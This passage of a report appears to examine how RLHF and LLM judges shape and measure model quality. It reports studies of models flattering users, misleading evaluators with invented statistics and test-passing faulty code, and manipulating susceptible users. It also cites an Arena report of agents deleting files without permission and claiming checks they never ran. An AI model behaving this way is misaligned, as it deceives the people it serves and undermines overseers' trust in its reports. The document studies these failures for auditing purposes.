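Agreeing with a user is another easy way to please them, and the rest of the theory by Shapira and colleagues explains when annotators' choices will encourage it. The theory compares pairs of answers in which one accepts the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices exactly, the reward model scores the agreeing answer higher on average when the average log-odds of annotators choosing that answer are above zero.

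Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of being chosen. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.1. One grossly flattering answer that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many mildly flattering ones that people slightly prefer.

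The effect of training also depends on the starting model. If that model agrees with a false belief with probability $p$, training changes the probability by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the change is small when the model almost never agrees.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that confirms it. They didn't test this, but it would be worth testing because Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts.

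Their experiments scored answers with public reward models instead of human evaluators. For each question with a false suggestion from the user, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Agreement earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so the result is less general than the paper's title suggests.

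Tests on newer models give conflicting results about which training stage increases sycophancy most. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed open models through each stage of training and had LLM judges count cases in which a model gave in to the user and ended up wrong. For OLMo 3, the rate of such cases rose by 8 percentage points when the model was trained to imitate example answers, by only 2.2 during direct preference optimisation, and by 11.7 during a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled in the preference stage and then stayed level.

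The two studies measured sycophancy differently, which may explain the conflict. Neither provides much evidence about human annotators, because OLMo's preference data didn't depend on human votes. In one part of the data, a GPT model picked the better answer. Another part paired answers from two models and treated one model's answers as preferred. Training on that part alone produced more sycophancy than training on all the data. If the preferred model is more sycophantic, training on its answers to neutral questions can apparently make a new model sycophantic too.

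An auditor who finds more sycophancy after preference training therefore can't assume that anyone rewarded flattery. More training also doesn't always make sycophancy worse. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, but larger scale and reasoning training made models more resistant to it.

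### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of the fear that training on approval teaches models to fool people. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program.

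Real people then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without being told which version had written each one. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often.

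| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

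The last column covers only questions both versions got wrong, so it isn't distorted if one version made harder mistakes than the other. After training, models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests evaluators wrote. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

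The evaluators' task was difficult even before training. The stories averaged 5,000 tokens, or about 15 minutes of reading, and random guessing would have been wrong only half the time. The reward in the programming task also didn't come from human preference. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest. The result is therefore as much a warning about weak automatic checks as about human votes.

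Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They read the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories. The model being trained couldn't find the right answer to those questions, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so only plausible argument could be rewarded. The trained model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

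Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment that used Arena votes, with three main changes. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, provided the full stories, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This undercuts their claim that the missing text entirely explains the pattern, since the newer model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference.

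Wen and colleagues responded in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long sources. Many annotators do lack that time, but the original paper didn't mention shortening the inputs or withholding the stories, and it presented its setup as standard practice.

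Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming problems were also missing some of their text, but they didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming models. The original experiment still shows that people can become worse at judging a model after it has been trained. We can learn little from it about how often this happens when the model and the reward model are given the evidence.

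### Llama 2 and Command

Hosking and colleagues provided earlier, weaker evidence from human ratings. In their experiment on tone, they compared each model's average quality with its average assertiveness. Llama 2 13B was more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of quality. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without reinforcement learning.

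This is at most a hint that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The two models came from different companies and differed in size, training data and starting point. Preference data had also influenced both, so the comparison can't show what happens without it. Hosking and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the test with equivalent base models.

The paper's own examples make this result harder to interpret. When asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, Command gave a recipe, while Llama 2 warned that making it at home might be illegal and that some recipes contain toxic ingredients. Llama 2 started on a recipe only when told to be authoritative, and even then it advised consulting a medical professional before drinking alcohol. RLHF may have made Llama 2 more responsive to instructions about tone, which could look like assertiveness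 in some answers and timidity in others.

### The GPT-4o update

Training on user feedback may be riskier than training on feedback from paid annotators, because a user can reward a model for something that makes only that user happy. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A problem limited to so few users would barely change an average score.

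OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in a real product in April 2025. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

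OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

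Most of the evidence before launch had favoured the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares them with other users. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy as such, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the experts' vague unease and launched the update.

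The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this change because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had added the same thumbs ratings to the training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will become more flattering and then do well in the test. The test could have caught a change that users disliked, but it was badly suited to catching one they liked that was bad for them.

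OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

The episode shows that user approval can lead a developer to release a bad update, but it doesn't establish how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases.

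### The case for training on preference

RLHF made language models much more useful, as annotators' preference for InstructGPT over the far larger GPT-3 suggests. However, this comparison uses preference to judge the success of preference training. The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues is less open to this objection because it measured accuracy on story questions against an answer key, and accuracy rose by 23 points. The reward model had been trained on people's general preferences, but it could still make a model's answers more accurate once the reward model had the story to check them against.

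The bell-curve model also supports training on preferences, up to a point. With a bias of 0.3, the trained model becomes more assertive, but its quality improves as much as it would with no bias. Someone who finds the new tone slightly pushy may still be much better off. The trade becomes a bad one when confident wording leads people to act on false claims, as it did in the shopping experiment.

Quality also doesn't require assertiveness. Command 52B combined relatively high quality with a modest tone, and Hosking and colleagues argue that developers should aim for such "humble" models. One way to do this is to measure assertiveness and subtract a penalty of $c$ per unit from the reward, which changes the ratio to $(b - c)\,\sigma_a^2/\sigma_q^2$. In the example, a penalty of 0.3 would exactly cancel the bias. A penalty of 0.5 would make the model 0.8 units less assertive for each unit of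 quality gained, and it might start to hedge even when it is right.

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. It is the smallest change to training that stops such agreement from becoming more common than in the starting model. In the example with the charming answers and $\beta$ at 0.5, subtracting about 1.7 from the reward of every agreeing answer would keep agreement at 50%. They haven't tested the penalty in training. It depends on software that can distinguish agreement from neutrality, and a model might learn to agree in ways the software misses.

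Current training rarely relies on preference alone. OpenAI's reward signals also cover whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour. Other developers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and checkable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. Suppose such a reward measured quality perfectly and had half the weight, with preference supplying the other half. The total would be

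$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(q + 0.3a) = q + 0.15a$$

and assertiveness would rise by 0.6 units per unit of quality instead of 1.2. Mixing reduces the problem in proportion to the weight taken away from preference. But rubrics and checkable rewards need validating too, and they may not reach the behaviour in question. For OLMo 3, one of the two studies found the largest increase in sycophancy during the stage with checkable rewards. A test of whether a maths answer is right doesn't penalise a model for giving in when a user later objects.

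### Comparing models before and after training

An auditor can measure these effects by saving the model before preference training and comparing it with the trained version on questions that have independently established answers. Annotators judge whether each answer is correct, without seeing the key or knowing which version wrote it. No annotator should see the same question twice, because they may do better the second time. The auditor then compares accuracy and the annotators' mistakes as well as approval. Invented figures show why:

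| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 62% |
| Correct answers that annotators accept | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that annotators accept | 30% | 50% |
| All answers that annotators accept | 66% | 75% |
| Annotators' error rate | 18% | 25% |

Approval rises by 9 points and accuracy by 2. If annotators had continued to accept only 30% of wrong answers, approval would have reached just 67%. A developer who tracked only preference would report a large success, even though nearly all of the gain in approval comes from wrong answers becoming more convincing.

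The acceptance rate for wrong answers can rise even if the model's style hasn't changed. Training may fix the obvious mistakes first, and annotators would then accept more of the remaining wrong answers because a higher share of them are subtle. Restricting the comparison to questions that both versions get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, removes most of this problem. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes about 90 such questions, by the same formula as in the test of tone. If both versions get the same 30% of questions wrong, the auditor needs about 300 questions in total.

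A third version of the model would help identify the cause. It should start from the same point and get the same amount of training, but with a reward for correctness or with feedback given after the outcome. If annotators become worse at judging that version too, the preference scores aren't the only cause. Saving a copy of the model after every stage of training would also show whether a change such as OLMo's sycophancy began before training on preference data.

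Questions with an answer key won't reveal paltering (misleading people with true statements) or emotional flattery. To detect these, the auditor can ask specialists to look for specific behaviours, or measure what people do after talking to each version of the model, such as whether they buy the right product. At least one measure used to approve a release should not be used in training.

A company can run this audit on any model it trains, but outsiders can run it only when the developer publishes intermediate models, as OLMo's does. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human evaluation for their whole study, a small expense compared with training a leading model.

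## Checking the automated substitutes for human votes

Human evaluation is slow, and developers want a score for every model version they train, so many replace human voters with an LLM judge or a reward model.

Developers usually validate both by running them on pairs that people have already judged and counting how often they pick the answer people preferred. Suppose voters compare 100 pairs like the one about autumn leaves, each with a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one, and prefer the polished answer in 60 of them. A judge that always picks the correct answer agrees with the voters 40% of the time, while one that always picks the polished answer agrees 60% of the time. A developer who selects for agreement will therefore keep the second judge.

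In ordinary data the more polished answer is often also the better one, so a judge that rewards polish can look accurate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested simple predictors that read only the surface form of the two answers. These reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-bench. A judge could therefore match about two thirds of those votes without understanding the answers. This doesn't prove that the voters chose on style, since good answers may look different from bad ones.

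Removing one surface clue can create another. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, controls for length by ensuring that the preferred answer is never longer than the rejected one. As a result, always picking the shorter answer is correct on 59.7% of pairs.

### AutoEval

Arena's AutoEval system uses a reward model to rank new models in less than an hour, before enough people have voted on them. It takes prompts and answers from live comparisons and has the new model write a replacement for one of the two answers. The reward model scores the replacement and the remaining answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference in scores into a fractional vote. Arena then combines these votes with human votes for the other models and computes a rating in the usual way.

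To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the live one. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval favored the same model as voters in over 90% of pairs whose ratings differed by more than 10 points, and in every pair whose ratings differed by more than 15.

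The reward model had no votes on the new models to learn from, so this is a good test of prediction. A 10-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%, so AutoEval can detect differences in popularity that no individual voter would notice. Its text reward model also predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than leading LLM judges.

A correlation of 0.98 still leaves room for mistakes near the top. If Arena used Spearman's formula, the usual one for ranks, then

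$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is how many places a model moves between the two rankings and $n$ is the number of models. With 40 models and a correlation of exactly 0.98, the squared moves add up to about 213, which is a typical error of 2.3 places. With only 15 points between first and third place on Arena's text leaderboard, AutoEval is better suited to shortlisting models, which Arena suggests, than to picking a winner.

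All these figures measure agreement with votes. If AutoEval predicted every vote perfectly, it would also reproduce the votes for answers containing false claims. Votes correlated only weakly with accuracy in Arena's factuality audit, and a ranking that closely matches the votes will have much the same weakness. If AutoEval had existed when Meta submitted its customised Llama 4 Maverick, a high score would have correctly predicted how people voted.

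To find out whether the reward model adds errors of its own, an auditor can take comparisons whose facts have been independently checked and count how often the voters and the reward model each chose the more accurate answer. If voters did so 57% of the time, a reward model that did so 52% of the time is worse than the people it replaces, while one that matched their 57% has only reproduced their weakness in judging accuracy.

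The published accuracy also may not hold when a developer uses AutoEval to choose among 50 variants of a model, because the highest-scoring variant is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Arena labels AutoEval scores and updates them once enough people have voted. The update should correct the rating unless voters overrate that variant for the same reason.

### Good rankings from poor verdicts

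A model judge can closely reproduce a human ranking without predicting individual votes well. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight open-weight models each judge about 25,000 comparisons among 55 models from Arena's data. The judges matched the human verdict of A, B or tie only 43.8% to 48.5% of the time, while guessing evenly among the three would match 33%. Yet their rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98. Each ranked model appeared in about 900 comparisons, so errors that didn't consistently favour particular models mostly averaged out.

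The ratings behind those rankings were less accurate. They differed from the human ratings by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, because the judges made strong models look too strong and weak models too weak. The usual method gives a narrow win, such as 9 to 8, the same weight as a decisive one, such as 8 to 2. Kargi and Salinas instead turned the score difference $s$ into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

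If $\beta$ is 0.5, the narrow win counts as 0.62 of a win and the decisive one as 0.95. With $\beta$ fitted to data, this approach cut the average error to 17.9 points, which is still more than the gap between first and third place on Arena.

A high rank correlation therefore can't justify using a judge on single answers. A company that wants to block individual wrong answers before customers see them needs to know how often each verdict is right.

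### The human standard

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argues that researchers adopted LLM judges before establishing what the judges measure. It questions four assumptions: that LLM judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can safely be used at scale, and are cheap.

They object to the first because agreement with people is evidence of validity only if the human judgements are valid. Annotators often work from vague definitions, and researchers then change the task for the judge. In SummEval, a common test of summarisation, people compared five summaries at once and rated each from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three papers used it to test judges on fluency. One gave the judge the original definition but confused poor fluency with "disfluency", a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The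 judges also rated summaries one at a time or in pairs, sometimes on a scale from 1 to 100. Agreement between human and judge scores is hard to interpret when people and judges were given different tasks.

Chehbouni and colleagues question the capability of language-model judges, citing evidence that they depart from the given definition of a criterion and confuse fluency with relevance. In one study, small changes in wording made safety judges classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. Using judges at scale also creates a risk that related models will write the training data, grade it and then grade the model trained on it. The low price of these judges doesn't account for their energy use or the income that crowdworkers lose.

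The problem with human judgements affects human votes as much as automated judges. If annotators never had a clear definition of fluency, going back to human votes will not help. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that automated judges can be valuable, for example in sparing people from reading traumatic material. Their literature review was not meant to be exhaustive, so it shows that these problems occur but not how often.

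### Biases that judges add

LLM judges can have biases that human voters lack. By October 2026, Google had published a method for auditing these judges, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Changing the judge can shift a model's score by more than the published margin of error. Kargi and Salinas point out that on the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79% with one judge and 49% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth, although the stated margins were only 2 to 2.5 points.

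Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, compared five models as judges and found that formatting affected their verdicts far more than answer order did. Most of the formatting bias favoured marked-up text over plain prose, a preference many voters share. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Averaging several judges could therefore reduce the length bias but probably not the formatting bias.

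*Auditing the Judge* began with 1,830 cases of unanimous mismatch between people's and models' judgements and looked for the features behind them. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's, according to *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (EconoTimes, 2026). To interpret these figures, an auditor needs to know how often a rewrite that keeps the original style reverses a verdict.

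Judges may also favour their own answers. In September 2026 Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If that is a relative increase, a model whose answers voters chose in 40% of comparisons would choose its own in 68%. The answers' popularity with voters can't explain this gap, but they may be more accurate in ways voters miss.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers to separate justified from harmful self-preference. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others, with each pair shown in both orders. The analysis focused on questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

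Models that solved more problems were also better judges, and most of their votes for their own answers were justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on a maths problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is usually the correct one. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is correct on each of 1,000 questions, and that the judge's own answer is correct on 950. If it picks its own answer on all of those and on 43 of the other 50, 95.7% of its votes for itself are right, but it rejects the other model's correct answer 86% of the time. Now suppose the other model is as good as the judge, so each is correct on 500 questions. If the judge behaves the same way, it will give itself 93% of the wins when the correct share is 50%.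 A judge that works well on weaker models can therefore be unreliable on models as good as itself.

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may favour itself, or it may not know how to solve the problem. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 86% of the time and the other model's 80% of the time, only 6 percentage points are self-preference. The other errors call for a more capable judge or more reasoning before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that such reasoning reduces harmful self-preference.

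Hiding the models' names isn't enough to remove self-preference, because leading models can recognise their own unlabelled answers (Mahbub and Feng, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*). An operator can use a judge from a different company, but Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges also favour models trained on data from a related model. Changing the judge can introduce other differences too. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that models trained to have different characters gave identical stories different scores, but favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

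### Whether judges notice what matters

Most tests of bias make an irrelevant change to an answer and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gave every answer the same grade would pass all of these tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* therefore adds a test of sensitivity, which measures how often the verdict changes when it should.

Chen, Chen and colleagues asked whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some of their edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Others broadened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it firmer, for example by deleting "may". Three people labelled the edits without knowing which version was the original, and an edit counted only if the majority agreed about its effect.

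Seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim broader or firmer. Broader claims changed the verdict about 38% of the time, firmer ones about 26%, and deleting a hedge only 21%. The judges were therefore weakest on confident wording, which also seems to make human annotators miss errors.

The 31.9% result is less damning than it looks. The researchers used a cut-off to convert the judges' grades into verdicts, so if the cut-off were 6, a judge that lowered its grade from 9 to 7 would count as having missed the change. They also chose cut-offs that kept verdicts stable on at least 90% of harmless edits. Looser cut-offs would have caught more of the real changes but raised more false alarms. The test also covered only one property, so a judge that misses a deleted "may" could still catch a factual error, such as the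 claim that the red pigment is there all summer.

An auditor should report stability and sensitivity separately, because averaging them can hide that a judge is useless. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 100% on stability and 0% on sensitivity, for an average of 50%, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit gets the same average with the two scores swapped.

### What debiasing can remove

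The obvious remedy for a biased judge is to tell it to ignore style. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this with citations in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. When two answers had the same content but only one displayed its sources, GPT-5.5 chose the one with sources 85.8% of the time on one dataset. As the instructions to disregard citations became stricter, worse answers with citations stopped winning.

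The researchers then used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but only one had citations, and that one omitted or weakened a step in its reasoning. In 91 pairs, two human annotators both preferred the complete answer. With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time. Under the strictest instructions, it chose that answer only 2% of the time and called nearly all the other pairs ties.

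The strictest prompt was a stress test that required ties, so that collapse isn't surprising. The milder instruction to put correctness first is closer to what developers use, and it also weakened the judges' preference for the complete answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose that answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79%, with the rest ties. Arguably these judges followed the prompt correctly, since both conclusions were correct. The prompt had changed what they were measuring from overall quality to correctness.

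A developer who checked only for obvious mistakes would have missed the problem, because the judges still picked the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time. On a leaderboard, extra ties shrink the gaps between models. If one model wins 64% of comparisons and the judge turns a random 90% of them into ties, its win rate falls to 51.4%, counting each tie as half a win, and its lead falls from 100 rating points to 10. The order stays the same, but the operator needs about ten times as many comparisons to establish it.

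Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by splitting the judging into two model calls. The first turns each answer into a record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations. The second compares the records. Judges then chose the complete answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. This method costs five to six times as much as a single call, and the first call may already do much of the judging, since it lists what is missing. The records can also contain mistakes, so an auditor should check a sample of them against the original answers.

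### Alternatives to predicting votes

Developers can also use measures that aren't designed to imitate a vote. Each still depends on a human decision, which needs its own check.

| Measure | What people still decide | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | Which criteria count, and how much | Have other experts write a rubric independently and see whether the ranking changes |
| Checkable answers | Which questions to ask, and what counts as correct | Look for wrong answers that pass and correct ones that fail |
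| Task completion | What counts as finished, and which side effects are acceptable | Have users try a sample of the results |
| Expert judgement of finished work | Whether the work is good enough | Repeat some judgements and include work by other professionals |

A rubric defines quality in writing, but a person or model still has to judge whether the criteria are met. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* summarises an audit by Roy and colleagues, which found that no source of rubrics was at once reliable, good at predicting preferences and hard to exploit. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* identified the better document less often when they used detailed checklists than when they simply chose between documents. An auditor can plant a serious error that the rubric doesn't mention and see whether the score falls.

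Checkable answers depend least on anyone's taste once the answer key exists, but they are only as good as the key or the tests. A faulty program can pass weak tests, so Chen, Wei and colleagues used MBPP+, a set of programming problems with more robust tests than the original MBPP. Checkable questions also leave out much of what people ask for, such as a kind reply to a grieving friend.

Measuring task completion means checking whether the product works. Arena's Interaction-as-a-Judge method has an AI agent operate an application that a model has built, much as a user would. Arena reported in November 2026 that training with rewards from these interactions alone raised a model by 50 Arena points, equivalent to a 57% win rate over the original. This is encouraging because the gain appeared on a different measure from the one used as the training reward. But both measures were Arena's, so an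 auditor would also want to know whether users could finish their own tasks more often.

An agent can complete a task and still do damage. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions and found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. A measure of task completion should also record what changed outside the task, and people have to decide which of those changes would make a completed task count as a failure.

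The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Evaluators still make an overall judgement, so they can be inattentive or miss mistakes in polished work, as Arena voters can. But they compare a complete piece of work with a professional standard, so every model can fail, whereas Arena always ranks some model first.

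The result depends on how demanding the evaluators are. To measure that, an auditor could commission a second professional to do some of the same projects and mix that work, unlabelled, with the agents' work. If evaluators accepted only 60% of the second professional's work, an agent that scored 50% would be much closer to professional quality than it seems.
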